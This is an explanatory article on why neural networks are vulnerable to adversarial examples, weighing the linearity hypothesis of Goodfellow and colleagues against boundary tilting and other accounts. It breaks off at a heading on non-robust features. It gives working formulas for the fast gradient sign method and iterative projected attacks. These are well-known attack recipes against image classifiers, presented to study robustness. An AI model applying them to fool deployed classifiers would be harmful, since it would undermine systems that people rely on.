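# The linearity hypothesis for adversarial examples and the role of architectural nonlinearity

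## What adversarial examples are and what "linear" means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the usual example, every pixel in a photograph shifts by an amount too small to see, and an image classifier that had correctly named the object now names something else. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, traces attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to 2004, when researchers fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters. Deep neural networks were shown to be vulnerable in 2013, and their failure was harder to understand because the same networks did very well on photographs they had never seen.

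Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing. Their search balanced the size of the change against the network's loss on the chosen label, and it succeeded on every image they tried. They could make AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, label images "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise is far less harmful. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when noise with a standard deviation of 1 had left them hardly readable, whereas adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

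They also found that adversarial examples made for one network caused errors in others. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half of a digit dataset and a third on the other half. They then made adversarial examples for one of the first two and enlarged the distortion to 0.1. The other network trained on the same half misclassified 98% of these examples, and the network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused under 3% errors.

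Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs are extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that speculation at the time centered on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. The 2013 results were already hard to reconcile with both ideas. Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks trained on different data, so, as Szegedy and colleagues said, they can't be a quirk of one overfitted model. Some of the digit classifiers they tested were also linear, with no hidden layers. One of these failed completely at an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two sigmoid networks with two hidden layers each.

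Goodfellow and colleagues reversed the early guess, arguing that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so that many tiny changes to a high-dimensional input add up. This is the linear explanation, or linearity hypothesis. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remarked in passing that it "appears to be true". Two years later they reported that linearity does not hold for a speech recognizer. The disagreement involves two easily confused questions: whether near-linearity makes networks vulnerable, and whether nonlinearity only makes adversarial examples harder to compute.

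### Sizes of change and kinds of attack

How slight a change is depends on the norm used to measure it. The maximum norm is the largest amount by which any one coordinate moves. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. In a digit image of 784 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8, while moving a single pixel by 1 gives 1 on both. The first change is therefore smaller by the maximum norm but larger by the Euclidean norm. Szegedy and colleagues minimized the Euclidean norm. Later work on the linear explanation mostly uses the maximum norm and lets no coordinate change by more than a budget ε (epsilon). Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

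Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the outputs, but can still train a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real target. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model other than the one it was made to fool.

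An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce an output the attacker chose, which is usually harder. The difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on random targets and on the easiest and hardest targets for each image. On a dataset with a thousand categories, an untargeted success can be trivial, such as making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

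### From the gradient to an attack

Write L(x) for the loss of a model with fixed weights on the input x and its correct label. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L(x) lists, for each input coordinate, how fast the loss rises when that coordinate rises. For a small change δ (delta), the first-order approximation of the loss is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x),

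where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. An attacker who trusts this approximation has an easy problem to solve. Each coordinate contributes its own product to the sum, and each may move by at most ε in either direction, so the best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

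x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted rise is 0.08. If the limit is on the step's Euclidean length instead, the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself, scaled to that limit.

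FGSM costs one gradient computation, which makes it the standard single-step attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended it by taking many small steps and computing a fresh gradient after each:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ).

α is the size of one step, and Π is a projection, which moves any point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. Under the maximum norm, the projection clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step, on a scale of 0 to 255, and took 10 steps when ε was 8. For a targeted attack, they computed the loss on the target label and took steps that lowered it.

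In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the iterative attack from random starting points in the allowed set, using as many as 100,000 starting points per image for a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss.

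Comparing the two attacks gives a rough test of linearity. If the loss were exactly linear across the allowed set, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so an iterative attack would repeat the same small step and finish where FGSM does. Any advantage for the iterative attack therefore means that the loss is not exactly linear. Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, using a 2016-era classifier called Inception v3. FGSM with a budget of 2 (out of 255) halved the accuracy, and larger budgets added little until 32. An iterative attack aimed at the least likely label caused the classifier to mislabel most images even at small budgets. The first gradient alone was therefore enough to do substantial damage, but the later gradients still added a lot.

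### Linearization error

A direct measure asks how wrong the first-order approximation can get. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, take the largest gap anywhere in the allowed set:

γ(ε, x) = max over all δ of size at most ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |.

This is the linearization error. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Qin and colleagues searched for it with a 50-step attack, which gives a lower bound. They measured it for networks under adversarial training, where the network learns from adversarial examples generated afresh during training. On small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a budget of 8/255, the error was around 10 for networks trained against one-step or two-step attacks and around 0.1 for those trained against four or more steps. For scale, a model that assigns equal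 probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

Other papers apply the same idea with different formulas, so their numbers aren't comparable. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) measures the gap on the network's raw score for its predicted class, not on the loss, and divides it by the size of the true score at the changed input. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) averages an error over random points in the allowed set, and reports a value roughly a hundred times smaller for adversarially trained ImageNet models than for normally trained ones. An average over random points can miss the error at the points an attack reaches, since attacks move in unusual directions.

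A small linearization error doesn't by itself make a model safe. Qin and colleagues prove that the change in loss is at most the change that the gradient predicts plus the linearization error:

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ · ∇L(x) | + γ(ε, x).

A straight function has γ = 0 but can have any steepness. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues examined steepness by calculating the most that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The results for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. This is only an upper limit on how much the whole network can magnify a change. As they pointed out, a high limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a low enough one would rule them out.

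The usual training loss is never negative, which affects how to interpret the measurements. Where the loss is close to zero, it can't be both steep and straight, because a straight line followed downhill would soon go below zero. Specifically, the largest rise that the gradient predicts can't exceed L(x) + γ(ε, x). Qin and colleagues derive a similar bound under some approximations. They conclude that reducing the linearization error along with the ordinary loss is enough to train a robust model, though on ImageNet they got better results by also penalizing the gradient term.

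None of this holds for the logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before it turns them into probabilities. Logits can be negative, so they can be both steep and straight. Logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, is an example. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score in favour of the correct class. Suppose z = 4 for some input and the allowed changes can push it down to −4. The loss then climbs from 0.018 to 4.018, a rise of 4, while the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of 0.14. The linearization error of the loss is about 3.9, even though z is exactly linear in the input. FGSM still finds the worst possible change, because lowering z as far as possible always maximizes the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is exact in this case. So a finding that robust networks have straighter losses does not refute the claim that steep,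 nearly linear logits make ordinary networks vulnerable, because the loss can curve even when the logits are linear.

### Four meanings of "linear"

People in this debate use "linear" in at least four ways, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

In the strictest sense, a model is linear if one weighted sum of the input features, plus a constant, gives its output for every input. Mathematicians call such a function affine, but machine-learning researchers often call it linear. The logits of logistic regression are linear in this sense, but those of a deep network with nonlinear units are not, except in degenerate cases.

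A network can also be piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into linear regions and the network is exactly one affine function inside each. The common ReLU unit, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero, is piecewise linear, and so is the maxout unit, which returns the largest of several affine functions. Composing piecewise-linear functions gives another piecewise-linear function, so every feed-forward ReLU network is piecewise linear as a whole, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains. Such a network can still be far from linear overall, because a piecewise-linear function with enough regions can approximate any curve. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) showed that depth lets a network reuse pieces of computation exponentially often,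 so the maximum number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

For the linear explanation what counts is a third meaning, that the network is nearly linear over the distance an attack travels. A function with a single bend shows how far this can come apart from piecewise linearity:

f(u) = 20 · max(0, u − 0.1) − u.

Suppose f is a loss and an attack starts at u = 0, where the slope is −1. Within a budget of 0.05, f is exactly linear, so the linearization error is zero. With a budget of 0.3, the gradient predicts that moving to u = 0.3 will lower f by 0.3, but f rises by 3.7, an error of 4. FGSM moves the other way, to u = −0.3, and raises f by only 0.3. An iterative attack from u = 0 ends at the same point because every gradient along its path points left. Restarting from random points fixes this because a third of the allowed interval lies beyond the bend, where following the gradient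 leads to u = 0.3 and the full increase of 3.7.

The toy function is just as vulnerable as a straight line that rises to 3.7, but a naive attacker would think it was safe. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that a model's gradients mislead attackers even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Mądry and colleagues found something similar in real networks. Some adversarial changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, so the first-order approximation predicted that the loss would fall when it actually rose.

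The fourth meaning applies to recurrent networks, which process a sequence such as audio or text one step at a time. At each step, the network uses the same function F to compute a new memory from the old one and the current input: h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)). Unrolling means writing this out as a deep feed-forward network with one copy of F per time step. After three steps the memory is F(F(F(h(0), x(1)), x(2)), x(3)), and a recording of a thousand frames becomes a network a thousand layers deep. Gradients with respect to the input then work as in any other deep network, and so do FGSM and the iterative attack. A change to the first frame passes through every later copy of F before reaching the final memory.

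Such a network can be linear in how memory passes from step to step without being linear in its input. For example, the update c(t) = c(t−1) + x(t)² carries the previous memory forward unchanged but squares the input. At an all-zero input, the gradient of the memory with respect to the input is zero, so the first-order approximation implies that small changes have no effect. Yet raising each of 100 inputs from 0 to 0.5 increases the final memory by 25.

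Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a recurrent design), ReLU networks and maxout networks are all "intentionally designed to behave in very linear ways" because linearity makes training easier. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, while an LSTM is most obviously linear in how it updates its memory, by addition. Neither feature guarantees what the argument about adversarial examples requires, which is that the network be nearly linear from input to output across the attacker's whole perturbation budget.

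## The case that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues start with linear models, where the first-order approximation is exact, and then argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. They first note that a digital photograph usually stores each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If two images differ by less than that at every pixel, a classifier should give them the same label, because a camera could easily have stored them as the same file. They therefore need to explain how a change that is negligible in every pixel can matter so much to the image as a whole.

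### How small changes add up

A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products, which gives w · x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η (eta) to the input, the output becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η,

so the attack changes the output by exactly w · η. With a budget of ε per input, the attacker gets the largest increase in the same way as in FGSM, from η = ε · sign(w). Each product is then ε times the absolute value of a weight, none of them cancel, and the total is

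w · η = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average absolute weight. Adding more inputs does nothing to the maximum norm of the perturbation, which stays at ε, but it adds more terms to the sum.

A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has n = 784. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If the unit computes the score of a logistic regression, this shift lowers the probability of the correct class from 99% to about 0.5%.

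If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random and all the weights have magnitude 0.05, each product is +0.0125 or −0.0125 with equal chance. The sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. The aligned perturbation changes the sum by 28 times that standard deviation, and 28 is the square root of n. Random signs would have to match the weights at all 784 pixels to have the same effect, and the chance of that is 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴. This is why networks that withstand heavy random noise can fail under a much smaller, deliberately chosen change. The advantage falls below √n if the weights differ in size, and it disappears for a unit that receives input from only one pixel.

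Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding one message inside another. A linear unit responds to any pattern that aligns with its weights, even when others in the image are far stronger.

The same sum shows how large ε must be to change a decision. Take a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of w · x. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, writes out a perturbation that moves every coordinate by 2|w · x| / (mn) and turns the score into its exact negative. Half of that brings the score to zero, so an attacker can flip the decision once ε passes

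|w · x| / (mn).

In the digit example, mn is 39.2, and an image with a score of 5 changes class when ε exceeds 0.13. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) gives the condition for other norms too. When the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the Euclidean length of w replaces mn.

Shrinking all the weights equally does not fix the problem, because halving every weight halves the score along with the shift, and the decision flips at the same ε as before. A penalty on large weights can therefore help only by changing which weights are large. When Goodfellow and colleagues penalized the absolute weights in the first layer of a network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left it stuck with more than 5% error on its own training data, while smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Goodfellow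 (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a published lecture, summed up the early work by saying that a strong enough penalty does eventually make a model robust, but with relatively bad accuracy on clean data.

### From linear models to deep networks

A deep network is not a single dot product, so Goodfellow and colleagues need a further reason to treat it as nearly linear, and they find one in how people train networks. Training adjusts each weight by following gradients backwards through the layers, and a unit whose output has gone flat passes almost no gradient back. Designers have therefore favoured units that stay close to linear over long ranges, such as ReLU and maxout (the 2014 paper also lists LSTMs). Sigmoid units are S-shaped and flat at both ends, but people who train sigmoid networks tune them carefully to keep the units mostly in the steeper, straighter middle part.

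If a network is nearly linear between x and x + η, the gradient at x plays the same role as w in the linear unit, and a single FGSM step should be enough to fool the network. This was a risky prediction in 2014 because the rival view, that extreme nonlinearity causes adversarial examples, implied that a one-step attack should mostly fail. On that view, the gradient at x should be a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away.

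Keeping units from saturating makes a network easier to train, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole network stays nearly linear over the distance of an attack, because many layers of slightly nonlinear units can combine into a highly nonlinear function. Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, described modern networks as "very piecewise linear", which could describe a network that is nearly linear over that distance or one that bends a great deal. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks are linear enough over that distance.

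### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM against several models, mostly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For MNIST they used ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1, which visibly changes the images. They argued that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, so a classifier should cope with shifts of this size, and that people can still read the digits easily.

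| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The softmax classifier has no hidden layers. It computes one linear score per digit and converts the ten scores into probabilities. The maxout network is a deep network, and a network of this kind misclassifies about 1% of clean digits. For CIFAR-10, the researchers first rescaled the images to give the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so a step of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

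Logistic regression trained to distinguish 3s from 7s is the clearest case, because FGSM is exact for a linear model. FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. The model is small and fits its task well, so overfitting is not a plausible explanation.

In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet, a deep network for classifying photographs, correctly labelled a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. That step is about the size of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can hold, and 36 times smaller than the step used on MNIST. On the linear account, the larger number of inputs makes up for the smaller step. ImageNet photographs at the usual size have 150,528 input values, so ε times the number of inputs is about 1,050, compared with 196 for MNIST. This comparison assumes that the average weights, or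 gradients, are equally large in both cases, which may not be true.

These results are good evidence that the loss surface is not too jagged for a gradient to be useful, because a single gradient at the starting image was enough to fool deep networks almost as often as it fooled a linear classifier. They are weaker evidence that the networks are close to linear, because FGSM succeeds whenever the loss is high enough at the perturbed image, whether or not it rose linearly along the way.

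Goodfellow and colleagues therefore also plotted how a maxout network's ten logits changed along the path of the perturbation. They used an image of a 4 and a network without any special training, and scaled the FGSM perturbation from negative to positive values. The logits followed conspicuously straight segments. The network classified the image correctly only in a narrow band around the original, and once the perturbation was large enough, it stayed wrong across a wide range. Adversarial examples along this line therefore form a continuous range, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had imagined them finely scattered like the rational numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why an adversarial example for one model often fools another by arguing that the perturbation's direction matters, rather than the exact point.

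The plot is suggestive, but it covers one image and one network. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so straight segments are guaranteed along any line, and the plot is informative only because the segments were long and the bends few. The distance covered is also a problem. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for a general audience, Goodfellow shows a similar plot for a photograph of a car, with the perturbation scaled from −10 to 10, and observes that the logits behave linearly far from the data. An attack takes place close to the data, and the logits could bend a good deal in the short stretch it crosses even if they run straight further out.

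Several control experiments fit the dot-product argument. If random noise mostly cancels out, training a network on noisy images should do little to protect it from aligned perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with +0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly between those two values. Under FGSM, their error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise.

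"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging many networks should cancel out. An average of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random starting point, had 91.1% error on FGSM examples designed against all twelve and 87.9% on examples designed against just one. Averaging does not help if all twelve respond in roughly the same linear way. A model trained to capture what digits look like, as well as to tell them apart, did no better, with 97.5% error.

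### Models that respond less linearly

If near-linearity makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, models that lack it should behave differently. The test case in the paper is a shallow RBF (radial basis function) network. An RBF unit compares the input x with a stored template μ, and its output falls as the distance between them grows. In the simplest form, the output is exp(−b · ‖x − μ‖²) for some positive number b. This output is close to zero unless the input is near the template, whereas a linear unit's output keeps growing as the input moves further in the direction of its weights.

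The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits under FGSM at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence on the mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The top class in an ordinary softmax over ten digits always gets at least 10%, so this network's class scores evidently don't have to add up to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, by which they mean that the networks' confidence is low when they are wrong.

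"Immune" is too strong a word for a model that misclassifies more than half of its inputs. Low confidence is useful because a system can set doubtful inputs aside, but Goodfellow himself points out that refusing to classify an adversarial example isn't a satisfying solution, since a spammer gains from messages that the filter leaves unclassified. The RBF network was also tested against only a single-step attack, which works best against linear models. An iterative attack, or one that searched for confident mistakes, might have been more effective.

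The models differ more on pure noise. The researchers generated 10,000 images by drawing each pixel independently from a normal distribution, and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A linear model should do badly on these images because its scores become more extreme the further an input lies from the training data.

The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the noise images, the softmax classifier on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. The linear account predicts the RBF result, but it doesn't easily explain why the softmax classifier, which is exactly linear, made far fewer errors than the deep maxout network. Under FGSM, the softmax classifier made more errors than the maxout network. So the degree of linearity can't by itself account for how badly a model does. Steepness and the output layer also matter. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the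 maxout network's softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, its errors on noise fell to 68%.

RBF networks would be an attractive remedy, but they generalize poorly on clean data. Moving or rotating a digit changes its distance from an RBF unit's template, so the unit may no longer recognize it. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between precision and recall. Linear units respond to nearly everything they should, but they also respond too strongly to unfamiliar inputs. RBF units are rarely wrong when they respond, but often fail to respond at all.

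They then tried to combine the strengths of both with deep RBF networks and other models built from quadratic units, which respond to squares and products of their inputs. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist adversarial perturbation had a high error rate on its own training set when trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. From this they infer a fundamental tension between making networks linear enough to train easily and making them nonlinear enough to resist adversarial perturbation. They add that more powerful optimization methods might one day overcome this trade-off.

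There is little evidence for the tension. The paper covers the quadratic experiments in two sentences, gives no error rates, and names only one of the designs, deep RBF networks. A model that can't fit its training data is also weak evidence about robustness, since part of its resistance may come from never having learned to respond strongly to anything. The failures do establish that this group could not train such models with the methods of 2014.

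Goodfellow and colleagues nonetheless call it "somewhat misguided" to single out deep networks for criticism, because deep networks are able to represent functions that resist adversarial perturbation. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes, given enough units. That includes functions that stay flat around each training image and change only in between. A linear classifier can't represent such functions because it has the same slope everywhere.

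Ordinary training doesn't require a network to learn a function that resists adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and his colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples as well as clean ones, it became more resistant to FGSM, though attacks that used more computation could still break it, as Goodfellow later acknowledged. The 2014 paper's discussion of representation attributes the problem to the training objective, but its conclusion allows that the model families themselves may be "intrinsically flawed".

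### Sufficient, necessary, or the actual cause

The abstract of the 2014 paper names linearity as the primary cause of vulnerability. The dot-product argument supports only the narrower claim that a linear model can have adversarial examples, so no exotic nonlinearity is needed to produce them. This undercut the early guess that nonlinearity was to blame. It leaves open whether linearity always has this effect, whether models without it are safe, and whether it is what makes deep networks vulnerable.

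Linearity in high dimensions doesn't always produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a counterexample from images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear classifier on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated the classes perfectly. Its weights were near zero for the left half and near 1 for the right half.

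With ε = 0.25, the formula εmn predicts a shift of 0.25 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 1,250, which is half the distance from a clean image's score to the boundary. That distance is 2,500, because all 5,000 informative pixels would have to move by 0.5 to reach the boundary. A change that large turns the right half mid-grey, and a person would also hesitate between the classes, so the model has no adversarial examples even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

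Tanay and Griffin also dispute the role of dimension. If an image gets more pixels while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the shift εmn grows in proportion to n, but so does the clean score w · x, and the ratio between them stays the same. They tested this on 3s and 7s by enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and adding a little noise. The classifiers for both sizes misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. To raise the error rate to 99%, they needed a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over all the pixels, both are about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions did not help the attacker.

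The objection holds for enlarged images but not in general. Enlarging a digit repeats information that was already there, so neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, and their contributions to the clean score add up just as the attacker's do. Suppose instead that the inputs are independent, each varying around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that all weights have size m. The clean score is then typically about m√n, because most of its terms cancel. The attacker's terms don't cancel, so the shift is still εmn, and the ratio of shift to score is ε√n. For 784 inputs and ε = 0.25 that ratio is 7, and it grows with every input added. The relative size of the shift therefore depends on how much the clean signal cancels, and the number of pixels is only a rough guide to that.

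Vilucchio and colleagues make the point precise and exclude cases like the black-and-white example, where changing the classifier's answer meant really changing the image. They call an attack consistent if it flips the model's answer but leaves the true score unchanged. When the true rule is linear, with weights w*, a consistent perturbation must be at right angles to w*, so it can exploit only the part of the model's weights that doesn't point along w*. A linear model whose weights line up exactly with w* has no consistent adversarial examples, however large the perturbation.

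Unless the match is perfect, the probability that a consistent attack exists approaches 1 as the dimension grows, provided the data are random and independent as just described and the model's mismatched weights are spread across the inputs. Models that put weight on only a few inputs can behave differently. Linearity therefore produces adversarial examples when many inputs vary separately and the model has learned slightly wrong weights on a lot of them, conditions that look easy to meet. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a similar distinction for deep networks, where linearity gives the attacker usable gradients but vulnerability depends on which directions the network is sensitive to.

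Linearity is also not necessary for adversarial examples. Goodfellow's own 2016 lecture lists decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers among the models that have them. Decision trees are the better counterexample, because a nearest-neighbour classifier is linear in places. Its boundary between two stored examples is a flat plane halfway between them. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.4, and its output is constant except for sudden jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and hundreds of small changes do not add up as the dot-product argument describes. An input that lies just on one side of a few thresholds is still vulnerable. The RBF network's 55.4% error rate is also evidence that linearity is not necessary, if one counts wrong answers and ignores confidence.

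The 2014 evidence about what causes adversarial examples in deep networks is indirect, and researchers who treat the success of FGSM as proof of linearity risk arguing in a circle. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper on data altered so that networks can't learn from it properly, measures a network's linearity by how much its accuracy falls under FGSM. By that measure, adversarially trained networks count as less linear than ordinary ones because they resist FGSM, yet their loss is much closer to linear. The fall in accuracy depends on how straight the network's response is, but also on how steep it is and how near the image lies to a decision boundary.

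*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by computing exactly where a network bends along a given line. An image and its FGSM example lay in different linear regions, and the network bent more often in the FGSM direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That is too strong, since the explanation needs only near-linearity, and counting bends doesn't measure how sharp they are. A line can cross many regions whose slopes hardly differ. Still, the extra bending in the FGSM direction is the opposite of what one would expect if attacks worked by finding the direction in which the network is most linear.

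Tanay and Griffin also question whether linear classifiers and deep networks suffer from the same problem. The perturbations that fool logistic regression on 3s and 7s are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues thought these perturbations had no recognizable connection with the two digits, but Tanay and Griffin found that the weights look much like the average 3 minus the average 7. An attack along those weights partly erases one digit and draws the other. By contrast, the perturbation that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon is invisible, and it looks like fine-grained noise when amplified. A theory that fits the digits exactly may therefore explain less about the panda, which is the case that first puzzled people.

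## Explanations that do not rest on linearity

A linear classifier that separates half-black images from half-white ones has no adversarial examples, but one that separates 3s from 7s has many. Both classifiers are exactly linear, so linearity cannot explain the difference, and the rival explanations attribute it to different causes.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin use the half-black images as one objection to the linear explanation. They also object that extra dimensions don't necessarily help an attacker, and that the perturbations for the digits look nothing like the noise that fooled GoogLeNet.

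Their own account starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values. A decision boundary has to separate the classes within this slice, but it also extends beyond it. The training images barely constrain the boundary in directions where the data hardly vary, so it can tilt until it runs close alongside the images and still separate the classes.

Take inputs with only two coordinates, u and v. In one class u averages +1 and in the other −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The coordinate v averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it carries no information. A classifier that goes by the sign of u gets 84.1% of inputs right, and an attacker must move the average member of a class by 1 to change its answer. Now suppose that the classifier goes by the sign of u + 20v. Because v is so small, the extra term rarely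 changes the sign, and accuracy only slips to 83.7%. But the boundary has turned by 87 degrees, and its distance from the average input is now

1 / √(1² + 20²) ≈ 0.05.

The attacker can reach it by moving v by 0.05 and leaving u almost unchanged. This shift is five standard deviations of v, so ordinary inputs almost never lie there and test accuracy does not reveal the vulnerability.

Tanay and Griffin work out the general case for normally distributed data. If the variance along the direction of tilt is a millionth of the variance in the other direction, turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees reclassifies only 0.2% of inputs. They measure tilt as the angle from the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. When a boundary passes roughly midway between the two averages, they use this angle to measure how strong the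 adversarial examples are.

They then varied this angle with regularization, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They trained linear support vector machines, which are fitted to leave the widest gap between two classes, to tell 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularization. The angle was about 4 degrees at the strongest level and 83 at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. As regularization weakened further, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the classifier's weights came to look like random noise.

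Tanay and Griffin found an even sharper contrast when they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. A classifier can get more than half of the noise images right only by memorizing them. With regularization, the classifier misclassified some training images and tilted by only 3 degrees. Without regularization, it fitted every training image, tilted by 87 degrees and had strong adversarial examples. The perturbations were barely visible and looked like fine-grained noise.

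This result undermines their own objection about how the perturbations look. If a linear classifier can be fooled by the same kind of noise that fooled GoogLeNet, the contrast between the digits and the panda is weak evidence about whether GoogLeNet is too linear. The contrast may exist only because the digit classifier was better regularized.

A defender of the linear explanation can also reply that the objection about dimension fails when the inputs vary independently, and that the half-black images are a counterexample only to the claim that linearity always causes vulnerability.

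The tilting explanation also relies on the arithmetic of the linear one. The distance from an input to a linear boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, and tilting lengthens that vector (from 1 to 20 in the example above) without raising the typical score. The two explanations complement each other because the dot product explains how small changes add up and tilting explains where the harmful weights come from. They conflict over whether linearity is enough by itself, and Tanay and Griffin are right that it is not. They also lead to different repairs for a vulnerable model, since the tilting explanation calls for better regularization and the linear explanation calls for a less linear model.

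But their evidence is about linear classifiers. They only hypothesize that overfitting causes a nonlinear equivalent of tilting in deep networks, mainly because the perturbations look alike, and they say that nobody knows how to regularize deep networks effectively. Overfitting is also hard to reconcile with the early finding that adversarial examples often fool networks trained on different data. If overfitting were the cause, the directions that attackers exploit should be useless for classifying new images, which an experiment can test.

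### Non-robust features

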